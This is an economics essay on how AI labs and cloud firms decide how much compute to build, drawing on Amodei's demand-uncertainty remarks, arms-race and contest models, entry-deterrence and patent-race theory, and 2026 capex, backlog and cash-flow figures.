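The construction delay is especially hard for AI labs because their revenue can grow several times over while a data center is being built. Dario Amodei described Anthropic's problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years.

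Amodei said that if a lab committed to a $1 trillion compute bill for one year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it. Even fivefold growth would bring in only $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Tenfold growth that arrived a year late would bring in $100 billion.

He was fairly confident about the technology, and had a hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He was less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five.

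Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel made the preemption argument, answering that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. The two-date example leaves out this possibility. A rival that overcommits to take an opportunity may not survive to profit from it, and the firm that waited may get a second chance, perhaps with cheap data centers for sale.

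Anthropic chose an amount that Amodei said would capture "pretty strong upside worlds" but not a full tenfold increase. Fortune (2026) described this as accepting the risk of not meeting all demand. Amodei also suggested, without naming any, that some competitors hadn't done the calculation and didn't understand the risks they were taking.

How much compute a lab should order depends heavily on what it can do with compute that its customers don't need. In an invented example, each dollar of compute brings in $1.50 if customers use it. If idle compute is worthless, a lab that cares only about its average profit should buy another dollar's worth only if the chance of customers using it is at least 67%. That threshold falls to 50% if the lab can recover 50 cents from idle compute, and to 29% if it can recover 80 cents. If two labs both see an even chance of $250 billion or $1 trillion in revenue,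 the one whose idle compute is worthless should order enough to serve $250 billion, while the one that can recover 80 cents should order enough to serve $1 trillion. Alphabet can use spare servers in its other businesses, so it could sensibly order far more than Anthropic on the same forecast.

Labs can use idle compute for research. Amodei gave a simplified example in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, split equally between training new models and serving customers. The $50 billion spent on serving supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is only $90 billion, serving takes $30 billion of compute at the same ratio. The lab loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute for training. If demand is $210 billion, the lab makes a $110 billion profit but has only $30 billion of compute left for training. On this account, a lab makes a profit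 when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it.

A lab that orders too much compute can use the excess to train a better next model, which partly compensates for the mistake. Amodei thought this compensation was limited, because each extra dollar of training improves a model by less than the one before. But a lab would value the extra training much more, and order more compute, if it believed a small research lead would soon become a large one.

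In the first half of 2026, AI firms lost more by ordering too little compute than by ordering too much. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, a rate of about $44 billion a year. If its revenue had grown at a tenfold annual rate from January, it would have reached a rate of only about $24 billion by the middle of that quarter. Anthropic had deliberately ordered too little compute for tenfold growth, and it expected its first quarterly operating profit in the same quarter, as one would expect from Amodei's account. Two good quarters don't show that ordering for $1 trillion would have been wise, since bankruptcy is far worse for a lab than lost sales.

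### Ways to build without committing everything

A firm can start building now without committing to the whole project. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modeled projects in which a firm spends money in stages, can build only so fast, and earns nothing until it finishes. The firm can slow down or stop as news arrives, so the money it spends on each stage buys the right to continue to the next.

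AI data centers suit this approach in one respect, because the chips cost the most and are installed last. If costs in the two-date example split roughly as Alphabet's infrastructure spending does, the firm can spend 35 on the building now and, if the news is good, 65 on chips next year. It then expects to make 52.5, instead of the 20 it would expect from committing the full 100 now. Starting now is better than waiting if the chance of preemption is above 25%, whereas the threshold would be 71% if the firm had to pay for everything at once. The first stage also secures land and power that a rival might otherwise take.

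Firms such as Alphabet give up some of this flexibility by ordering chips in advance, because chips are also scarce. A firm that orders chips only after finishing its building may receive them too late to meet demand.

Leasing moves the risk to the landlord but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a landlord builds the data center now for 100 and gives the firm the right to take it next year for the same price. Half the time the firm walks away, and if nobody else wants the building, the landlord loses 100. The landlord must therefore charge 50 for the right. This reduces the firm's expected profit from 70 to 20, the same as if it had built the data center itself. If another tenant would pay 60, the landlord loses only 40 when the firm walks away and can charge 20, so the firm expects 50. But the firm would also expect 50 if it built the data center itself and could find the same tenant.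 Leasing therefore helps most when the landlord is better at finding tenants or can more easily bear the loss. The firm must also be free to walk away, and a 30-year lease mostly prevents that.

These arrangements depend on somebody else wanting the compute. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that once the company's newer Blackwell chips had shipped, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." Amazon took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early, then cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five. Huang was wrong while compute stayed scarce, because buyers still wanted Hopper chips, which include the H100. But demand can vanish when an industry has overbuilt, as it did after the telecommunications boom. By 2001, Dubach notes, only 5% of installed fiber capacity was in use.

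## Does one firm's spending push its rivals to spend more or to give up?

A firm that sees a rival increase its compute budget may raise its own for fear of falling behind, or it may save its money because it thinks it can't catch up. The effect of one firm holding back depends on which of these its rivals would do. If firms copy each other, one firm's restraint slows them all. If its rivals are spending little because it is so far ahead, its restraint tempts them to spend more.

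### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews, follows two countries' stocks of arms, *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

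The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's stock. The burden terms *a* and *b*, which Richardson called fatigue, measure how much a country's own stock slows its arming. The grievance terms *g* and *h* represent motives that lead each country to arm even if its rival is unarmed. For AI firms, the stocks would be compute, and the burden would include financing it and replacing old chips. The grievance terms would represent the compute a firm wants for its own customers whatever its rivals do.

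The race settles down if *ab* > *kl*. If the first country adds one unit, the second eventually adds *l*/*b* units in response, and the first then adds *k*/*a* units for each of those. The additions shrink from round to round only if (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) is less than 1, which is the same condition. If the product is greater than 1, the additions grow each round and both stocks increase without limit.

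If two identical firms have invented values of 0.5 for the burden, 0.3 for the reaction and 20 for the last term, each ends up with 20 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 100 units of compute. If the reaction is 0.4, each ends up with 200, and at 0.5 they never stop adding compute. Three identical firms never stop even at 0.3, because each reacts to two rivals and 2 × 0.3 is more than 0.5. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable in this way even though every pair of them is stable.

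Critics find the equations mechanical, and Richardson partly agreed, describing them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model have no budget and no prize to win, and a larger rival always makes them build more rather than give up. Richardson thought runaway growth could end in war. Smith adds that it could also end in bankruptcy, which is the more likely danger for a firm.

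Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Military spending by the two alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which Richardson took as support. But Smith points out that it would have grown in the same way if each side's own arms industry had driven it, or if both sides had been responding to a third. AI firms' budgets could likewise rise together because all the firms see more customers. India and Pakistan seemed to follow the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann and colleagues, 2016) found that many of its simulations failed to converge, and that data from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea contradicted an important prediction of the equations.

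### Why a firm matches small budgets and retreats from large ones

The contest model lets a firm stop and think. Suppose that two firms compete for a prize *V*, with decisiveness *r* at 1, and let *x* and *y* now stand for what the firm and its rival spend. The firm's expected profit is *Vx* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*. Another dollar raises its chance of winning by *y* / (*x* + *y*)², so it should stop when *V* times that amount equals 1. Its best response is therefore

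*x* = √(*Vy*) − *y*

The table applies this to a prize of $900 billion.

| Rival spends, $ billions | Firm's best response, $ billions | Firm's chance of winning | Firm's expected profit, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 83% | 625 |
| 100 | 200 | 67% | 400 |
| 225 | 225 | 50% | 225 |
| 400 | 200 | 33% | 100 |
| 625 | 125 | 17% | 25 |
| 900 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When a rival spends more, a firm that is ahead does best to spend more too, while a firm that is behind does best to spend less. A firm's best response rises until the rival spends *V*/4, or $225 billion, and then falls, a shape that *Strategically equivalent contests* describes as an inverted U. When the rival spends very little, the firm is so far ahead that another dollar hardly changes its chance of winning. As the rival gets closer, the outcome becomes less certain and each dollar has more effect. Once the rival is ahead,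 the firm would have to spend a great deal to recover a small chance of winning.

Two evenly matched firms barely react to each other. If both spend $225 billion and one cuts its budget by 10%, the other's best response falls by less than $1 billion. In Richardson's equations, the other firm would have followed the cut.

### What happens when one of three firms cuts back

With three firms and the same prize, each spends $200 billion in equilibrium and expects a profit of $100 billion. Suppose that one firm publicly commits to spending only $100 billion. Each of the others then spends an amount *x* that satisfies

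900 × (100 + *x*) = (100 + 2*x*)²

In the model, when one of three equal firms cuts its spending from $200 billion to $100 billion, each rival raises its own to about $217 billion. These increases offset about a third of the cut, so total spending falls from $600 billion to about $534 billion. The restrained firm's chance of winning drops from 33% to 19%, and its expected profit falls from $100 billion to about $68 billion.

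The rivals' reaction accounts for the smaller part of that loss. If they had kept spending $200 billion each, the restrained firm would have expected a profit of $80 billion. It loses mainly because $100 billion is too small a budget against two rivals spending that much. The others each now expect about $149 billion, and together they gain more than the restrained firm loses, so the three firms' joint profit rises by about $66 billion.

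The table extends the calculation to other commitments, in billions of dollars.

| One firm commits to | Each of the others spends | Total | Committed firm's expected profit | Expected profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 450 | 0 | 225 |
| 100 | 217 | 534 | 68 | 149 |
| 200 | 200 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 178 | 656 | 112 | 66 |
| 500 | 125 | 750 | 100 | 25 |
| 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

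A firm that commits to $300 billion does better than in the ordinary equilibrium, but only because its rivals see the commitment and cut back. If they kept spending $200 billion each, its expected profit would be about $86 billion, less than in the ordinary equilibrium. Because the gain depends on rivals seeing the commitment, a firm has a reason to announce a large budget early and sign contracts it can't easily escape. To drive both rivals out, it would have to spend as much as the prize is worth.

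### Building capacity to keep rivals out

Economists have studied such commitments mostly in ordinary markets, where an established firm wants to keep out a new one. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms can deter entry by holding so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. Some of that capacity can sit idle unless someone enters. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible, so a newcomer can't hope that the established firm will remove it. In Spence's model, customers pay higher prices, and the industry spends more than it needs to produce its output.

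Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, argues that spare capacity doesn't deter a newcomer that expects it to stay idle after entry. An established firm may threaten to flood the market, but once a rival has entered, it may earn more by producing less and keeping the price up. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, makes an exception for growing markets, where capacity that is idle today can still deter entry.

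*Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) showed that uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive. An example adapted from the paper starts with known demand, where the price in dollars is 300 minus the number of units sold. Each unit of capacity costs $100 to build and $100 to run, and a newcomer must build at least 20 units. If the established firm builds 80 units, a newcomer's 20 would push the price down to $200, which only just covers the cost of each unit. The newcomer stays out, and the established firm earns $1,600. It would earn only $1,250 if it built 50 units and let the newcomer in.

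Now suppose that customers are equally likely to be willing to pay $67 more or $67 less for each unit. In a weak market, the established firm would leave some of its 80 units idle to protect the price, so the newcomer can now expect to profit on average from entering. Keeping the newcomer out would take about 103 units and leave the established firm an expected profit of about $330. It would do better to let the newcomer in, with an expected profit of $1,250.

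AI chips partly fit the deterrence argument because most of their cost comes before anyone uses them, so a cloud company that owns them would rather rent them out cheaply than switch them off. A newcomer can therefore expect a price war if it adds to a glut. But the threat fades as the chips age, and the company must keep buying new ones to maintain it. Capacity also deters established rivals less, because they have already paid for their own chips and would keep running them too. Amazon's spending is therefore a greater threat to a firm considering its first large data center than to Microsoft.

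### When laggards drop out of a race

Firms in a long race can see who is ahead and change their plans before it ends. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a trailing firm's willingness to continue depends on whether it can leapfrog the leader. In their starkest model, a firm's chance of making a discovery depends only on how long it has worked on the problem, and both firms would lose money if neither quit. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The other firm would have to quit then, and because it can foresee this, it quits at once. It does so however small the leader's head start is, even if its own chance of winning is almost as good.

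A follower has reason to stay if it might get ahead. It could be lucky in an early stage of the research, or it could catch up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues modeled the second possibility with firms that learn of each other's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step toward the discovery, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Near the end of the race, the firms behave as follows:

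- If they are level, both take two steps.
- If one is a single step behind, it either sprints or quits, choosing at random. The leader randomly chooses between one step and two, so that the follower can't count on catching up.
- If one is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to one step at a time.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 15, and the leader has four steps to go. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model's formulas. If two firms are level, each expects a profit of 20. A firm that is one step ahead expects about 75, and a firm that is two steps ahead expects 80. The follower expects nothing in either case. The first step of the lead is worth far more than the second because it makes the follower quit 92% of the time. Two firms that are level also spend a total of 60 to reach a discovery that a single firm would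 have reached for 20.

A larger prize makes level firms compete for longer. In the example, they are certain to sprint once six steps remain, or once ten remain if the prize is raised to 160. But a firm two steps behind would still give up. If AI labs come to expect larger profits, close rivals should therefore spend more, while distant ones may still give up.

In some other models, a firm that falls behind slows down but doesn't give up. Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro, in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), found a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

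Laboratory experiments give these predictions mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found more support for a version of the Fudenberg race in which each player gains an extra step if both invest. Players made the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead, and the least when they were behind. Players who started level also wasted more money. Players in unequal races still wasted some, although the theory predicts no waste there, so some kept going when they should have quit.

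The frontier AI labs resemble firms that are nearly level more than firms that are far apart. The gaps between them are small, the lead changes often, and a lab can hide its progress until it releases a model, so a lab that is slightly behind has a reason to keep spending. These economic models imply that spending would fall if one lab got clearly ahead.

### When a rival's success is encouraging

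In all the patent races discussed so far, firms know how hard the problem is. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that when they don't, a rival's success at an intermediate stage has two opposite effects. It discourages the follower by widening the gap, but encourages the follower by suggesting that the problem is easier than it had thought. The follower may speed up or slow down, depending on which effect is larger.

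Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that a new training method can work. If it can, each year of research has a 40% chance of success, and if it can't, research always fails. The lab's chance of success this year is therefore 20%, so if a year of research costs $12 billion, the reward must be at least $60 billion to justify it. Once a rival succeeds, the lab knows that the method works, and its own chance doubles to 40%. A reward of $30 billion is now enough to justify continuing. If coming second is worth $40 billion, the rival's success keeps the lab in a race it would otherwise have left.

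Failure has the reverse effect. If the lab and its rival both try for a year without success, the lab should lower its belief that the method works from 50% to about 26%, which leaves it about an 11% chance of success in the next year. Even a reward of $100 billion would no longer cover the cost. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms without success grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. At a given level of optimism, each firm tends to invest more when it has more competitors. But the number of firms also affects how quickly optimism changes, so adding competitors doesn't always increase research at every date.

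Choi's argument implies that a firm has an incentive to hide an early success, which Choi suggests could help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. An AI lab has to weigh that incentive against its need to show results to customers and investors.

Rivals can learn about the market in the same way. If one lab's coding tool earns billions, other labs learn that customers will pay for such tools. In the two-firm contest with a prize of $900 billion, a firm's best response to a rival that spends $400 billion is to spend $200 billion. If the rival's spending convinces the firm that the prize is worth $1.6 trillion, its best response rises to $400 billion. A budget large enough to discourage a firm can therefore lead it to spend more if it raises the firm's estimate of the prize. Because of the winner's curse, though, a careful firm should trust a rival's sales more than the rival's budget.

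A leader may also make its followers' research more productive. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) observe that this can't happen in standard lottery contests, such as the one behind the best-response table, because more effort by the leader always makes the follower's next dollar less effective. They build a contest that allows either effect. For AI labs, both seem possible. A leading lab takes customers and scarce chips from its followers, but they can copy its methods, hire its researchers and train their models on its outputs. The easier it is to imitate the leader, the less its spending will discourage the others.

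### When a rival's better model makes a firm's own worth less

A lab's model can lose value when a rival improves its own. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model labs whose customers compare capability and price. If prices are equal, the Tullock formula gives each lab's market share, with the capability of its model in place of spending. The exponent, *θ*, here measures how sensitive customers are to differences in capability, and Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.5. Four equal labs each have 25% of the market. If one makes its model 50% more capable, its share rises to 48% and the others' shares fall to 17% each.

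Zhang and Zhang call this pressure the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. In one simulation, they permanently raised one lab's research spending by 50%. Its three rivals' models then lost over 40% of their value a year, up from 23%. Within five years, the lab had nearly the whole market. To keep their market share, the rivals would have had to spend about 1.7 times as much on research as before.

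These figures are illustrations more than measurements. The 23% is the sum of 8% ordinary depreciation and the technological frontier's 10% annual advance times a multiplier of 1.5. But the paper's formula for the multiplier gives about 2.9, which would put the starting rate near 37%. The simulation also keeps rivals' investment policies fixed as they lose customers, so it doesn't show how they would react.

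In the economic model, a head start does not always lead to monopoly. Labs that began with very unequal AI models converged within about ten years if they learned little from their users' data, but if they learned a lot, an initial data advantage of 10% grew until one lab had the whole market. Business contracts that forbid labs from training on customers' data make monopoly less likely.

In the model, a lab that has fallen behind has less reason to invest, even though it would have to invest more to keep its customers. A lab with a quarter of the market gains about 0.47 percentage points of market share by improving its AI model by 1%, while a lab with 17% gains only 0.36 points. But a lab with more than half the market gains more from each improvement as a rival catches up. Zhang and Zhang state that a rival's progress always lowers the value of further capability, but their proof covers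 only labs with less than half the market. A dominant lab would thus respond to a challenger by investing more, as the leading firm does in the two-firm contest, while a small lab might do better to give up.

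## Do the spending figures fit a race, or something else?

AI firms' budgets have risen together, as the arms-race models predict. They would also have risen together if every firm had been filling its own customers' orders, if all of them had shared exaggerated hopes, or if their managers had wanted to run bigger companies. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix may differ from firm to firm, but each makes a testable prediction.

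| Explanation | Why firms build | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for position | To take profit from rivals, or to stop rivals from taking theirs | Firms that hold back keep their customers and profits |
| Response to demand | Customers will pay enough to cover the cost | Firms keep expanding while chips sit idle or rents fall below cost |
| Shared overoptimism | Firms and lenders overestimate what AI will earn, and money is cheap | Revenue keeps up with the forecasts that firms borrowed against |
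| Managers' preference for growth | Managers gain status or pay from a larger firm, at the shareholders' expense | Share prices rise when firms announce more spending |

The last explanation goes back to the economist Michael Jensen, who argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend the surplus instead of returning it to shareholders. The large technology firms had plenty of cash when the boom began.

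### Orders and shortages

Order backlogs, which are contracts signed but not yet delivered, are the best evidence of demand. Google Cloud's backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that it had reached $561 billion by September 2026. Alphabet expects more than 55% of that to become revenue within 24 months, an average of at least $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was about $123 billion at an annual rate, so existing contracts alone would more than sustain that rate for two years.

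Microsoft's backlog is larger but depends more on one customer. Microsoft (2026) told analysts in July that its backlog had grown by 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion of the total and at least 70% of the year's increase.

A race among AI labs looks like healthy demand in the accounts of the cloud companies that supply them. OpenAI may be ordering compute from Microsoft to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google, but to Microsoft the order is ordinary demand. However, nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from outside the frontier labs, as did all the growth in its backlog that spring. The backlog stayed flat in the following quarter, at $677 billion, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026).

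A firm's actions are better evidence that it is short of capacity than its statements. Microsoft and Alphabet both had customers waiting. When Microsoft's engineers got more work out of its existing chips in the spring, the company sold the extra capacity within the same quarter. Alphabet is renting capacity from other cloud companies even though it expects this to reduce its profit margin.

Cloud revenue has also grown about as fast as capex at Microsoft and Google. Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, nearly $10.8 billion more than a year earlier, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. Google Cloud's revenue roughly doubled to $30.7 billion. Their combined cloud revenue rose by about 70%, while the two firms' capex rose by about 64%. The gap is wider at Amazon. By Fitzgerald's count, capex at AWS doubled in the same period, while Amazon expects AWS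 revenue to grow by a little over 40% a year.

Some of the extra spending bought no extra compute. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive, and Microsoft cited higher component prices as one reason for its capital spending in the spring quarter. Growth in spending therefore overstates growth in capacity. The price rises don't help distinguish a race from ordinary demand, because firms would bid up memory chip prices in either case.

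### Forecasts and share prices

Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts' average forecast for the five largest spenders' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If analysts had been using all the available information, each revision would have been as likely to go down as up. A long run of upward revisions means they adjusted too slowly, but all four explanations are compatible with that.

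In April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their results within two minutes of each other, and Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their budgets (Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*). Neither could have been responding to the other's announcement. They may have had a common reason, such as component prices or stronger demand, or each may have acted on what it already expected the other to do.

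Investors reacted differently to the two increases. Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% in late trading, while Meta's fell more than 6% and were down about 10% by the next day, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Alphabet had $20 billion of quarterly cloud revenue, while Meta had no cloud business. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop.

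This makes a preference for growth more plausible at Meta than at Alphabet. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's votes, so unhappy shareholders can't remove him. But voting control is a poor guide to which firms spend most freely. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes, and no shareholder holds a majority at Amazon, whose capex grew the fastest of the four in the year to the third quarter.

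By July, investors had become less forgiving of Alphabet too. Its shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its spending range from $190 billion to $205 billion, Mint reports. The company lost about $275 billion of market value, 18 times the $15 billion increase. That loss is too large to reflect only the cost of that year's equipment, so investors must also have changed their minds about how much Alphabet would have to spend in later years or what it would earn.

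Alphabet's shares then fell about 13% in one day in October, their worst day since the company went public, although it had left its spending guidance for 2026 unchanged. International Business Times Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026) gives several causes: slower growth in search advertising, a warning from Alphabet that capex would rise sharply in 2027, and an $8.2 billion loss, mainly on its stake in SpaceX, that cut its profit. The fall is therefore weak evidence about what investors thought of the AI spending.

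Microsoft's shares rose by about 5% in late trading that week. The company had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50 billion analysts expected, and its free cash flow was more than double their estimate. Investors were rewarding the lower spending, even though it was partly due to suppliers delivering some capacity late.

Even if higher spending caused a firm's value to fall, that wouldn't prove its managers were putting their own interests ahead of shareholders'. In a contest, news that every firm must spend more to keep the same chance of winning lowers the value of all of them, including when their managers serve shareholders faithfully.

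### Spending more than the cash coming in

In July, forecasts implied that the five largest spenders would generate about $340 billion more operating cash in 2027 than in 2025 and spend about $534 billion more on capex, or $1.57 of extra capex for every extra dollar of cash. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow at the four largest fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

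A fast-growing firm can have a ratio like this even if all its projects are profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each $100 billion of compute brings in $35 billion a year for five years, starting the year after purchase, for a return of about 22% a year. If the firm spends $100 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $400 billion in the third, it receives nothing in the first year, $35 billion in the second and $105 billion in the third. From the second year to the third, its capex grows by $2.86 for each extra dollar of cash it receives. If it then keeps spending $400 billion a year, its yearly cash receipts first exceed its spending in the sixth year.

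Jensen argues that managers can waste surplus cash because they don't need to ask anyone for it. Once the surplus runs out, outsiders have to agree to fund the spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. If a taste for growth had been the main cause, spending should have slowed as the surplus disappeared, but it accelerated. Overoptimism explains this better, provided that the lenders were overoptimistic too.

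The firms depend on lenders to very different degrees. Oracle's capex rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, while Microsoft still had cash left over in the third quarter and repaid $4.85 billion of debt. Tighter credit would therefore help test whether cheap finance is driving the boom. If it is, Oracle should cut back much sooner than Microsoft.

The gap between spending and cash flow may be wider than lenders expect. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports one equity analyst's projection that the four largest spenders will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. But if they spend about $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks likely, they will have spent nearly all of that $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027.

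### How productive would AI have to be?

Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms are investing rationally and work out what the firms must believe about AI.

In their model, the capital that firms want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity rises by a factor of *G*, firms want *G* times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the capital wears out each year and that the five firms' 2022 capex of $155 billion only replaced what had worn out. The firms therefore started with $620 billion of capital. From 2024 through 2027 they replace one year's wear at the old scale, add the new capital, and then replace three years' wear at the new scale:

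total spending = 620 × [0.25 + (*G* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *G*]

The firms' actual and projected spending over those four years totals $2,452 billion, which makes *G* about 2.7. In the model, a gain of that size almost doubles what the existing equipment can produce, and output grows further as firms add capital. The calculation assumes that the last dollar of investment only breaks even. If firms think it will make a profit, they must expect a larger gain.

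Wachter and Wachter recognize that this measures managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. They also cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on winner-take-all research races. Each firm may invest as if it will win an outsized share, so total spending can exceed what any consistent set of beliefs would justify.

In the three-firm model used earlier to measure overspending, the firms together build about 3.6 times as much compute as a single owner would. This assumes that the industry's revenue grows with the cube root of its compute, which matches the role of capital in Wachter and Wachter's model. If the firms had been building like a single owner in 2022 and then started competing for the same customers, their capital would have grown 3.6-fold with no gain in productivity, so new competition could account for more than the whole boom.

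The estimated productivity gain of 2.7 is too high if competition between the firms has intensified since 2022. That is probably what happened, since cloud companies already competed for customers in 2022 but had not yet committed their budgets to AI. If the firms had been competing just as hard then, the rivalry would have inflated their original capital as well as their later spending, and the estimate would stand. As a rough guide, if firms have invested 1.5 times the efficient amount since 2024, as in the BIS baseline, and did not overinvest before then, the implied gain drops from 2.7 to 1.9.

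Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming each expects to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain is a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the gain is large even for individual firms. But the calculation still includes the effect of competition, because a firm that expected to take over its rivals' customers would build more even if the technology did not improve. It is also hard to see why the same technology would make Oracle six times as productive and Amazon only twice. Oracle started from a small base and is trying to join the largest cloud companies, so much of its growth could be an attempt to gain market share.

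The estimate could also be too low. Firms may invest less than AI's prospects justify because their managers are cautious or because scarce capacity keeps prices high.

### When overoptimism pays for something lasting

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) describes how an overvaluation of AI could leave the economy permanently richer, so money invested on excessive expectations is not necessarily wasted.

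In Caballero's model, the economy can settle at either a small or a large stock of AI capital. A large stock sustains itself because AI shifts income toward the owners of capital, who save much of it, and their savings lower interest rates enough to make the stock worth keeping. Investors who price everything correctly would never move the economy from the small stock to the large one, but investors who expect too much might, because they bid up the value of AI capital and firms respond by building more. If the stock passes a threshold before investors discover their mistake, prices fall but the capital remains worth owning and replacing. Otherwise, the economy returns to the small stock.

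The outcome thus depends on whether capital builds up faster than investors learn. In the model, investors' belief in an extra return fades as *x*₀ / (1 + *h*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is the initial belief, *t* is the time in years and *h*₀ measures how fast they learn. The belief needed to sustain the boom also falls as capital accumulates. In an invented example that holds the pace of building fixed, investors initially expect an extra return of 6% a year. To sustain the boom, they must expect at least 4% at first, and this minimum falls by one percentage point a year, reaching zero after four years. If *h*₀ is 0.5, they expect 4% after one year, 3% after two and 2.4% after three, which is always enough. If *h*₀ is 2, they expect only 2% after one year, when the minimum is still 3%, and the boom collapses.

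When the boom succeeds, workers' wages rise, although their share of total income falls. The owners of capital bear the loss because they invested at prices that later dropped.

Caballero offers this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is. The model has identical investors and leaves out competition between firms and the chain of bankruptcies that a debt-financed crash could cause. Because chips age quickly, the data centers would be a lasting gain only if firms still found it worth replacing the chips after the crash.

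### Fiber and shipping

During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, the industry widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. Firms built far more fiber than was needed, even though demand was growing very fast.

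AI firms differ so far because customers are using their chips almost as soon as they arrive. If the firms have made a similar mistake, it is in the capacity due to open in 2028 or 2029. Today's shortages are weak evidence about demand for that capacity, because the firms signed many of the contracts for it expecting growth that hasn't happened yet.

Cargo shipping is a closer parallel, because ships take years to build and owners often order them when freight rates are high. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied ships that carry bulk goods such as coal and grain in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015). When ships were earning a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered more of them, but returns over the following years were low. Greenwood and Hanson found that owners expected high demand to last too long and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order. Freight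 rates can also swing sharply, as when the Baltic Dry Index, a measure of the cost of shipping bulk goods, fell by 94% between May and December 2008.

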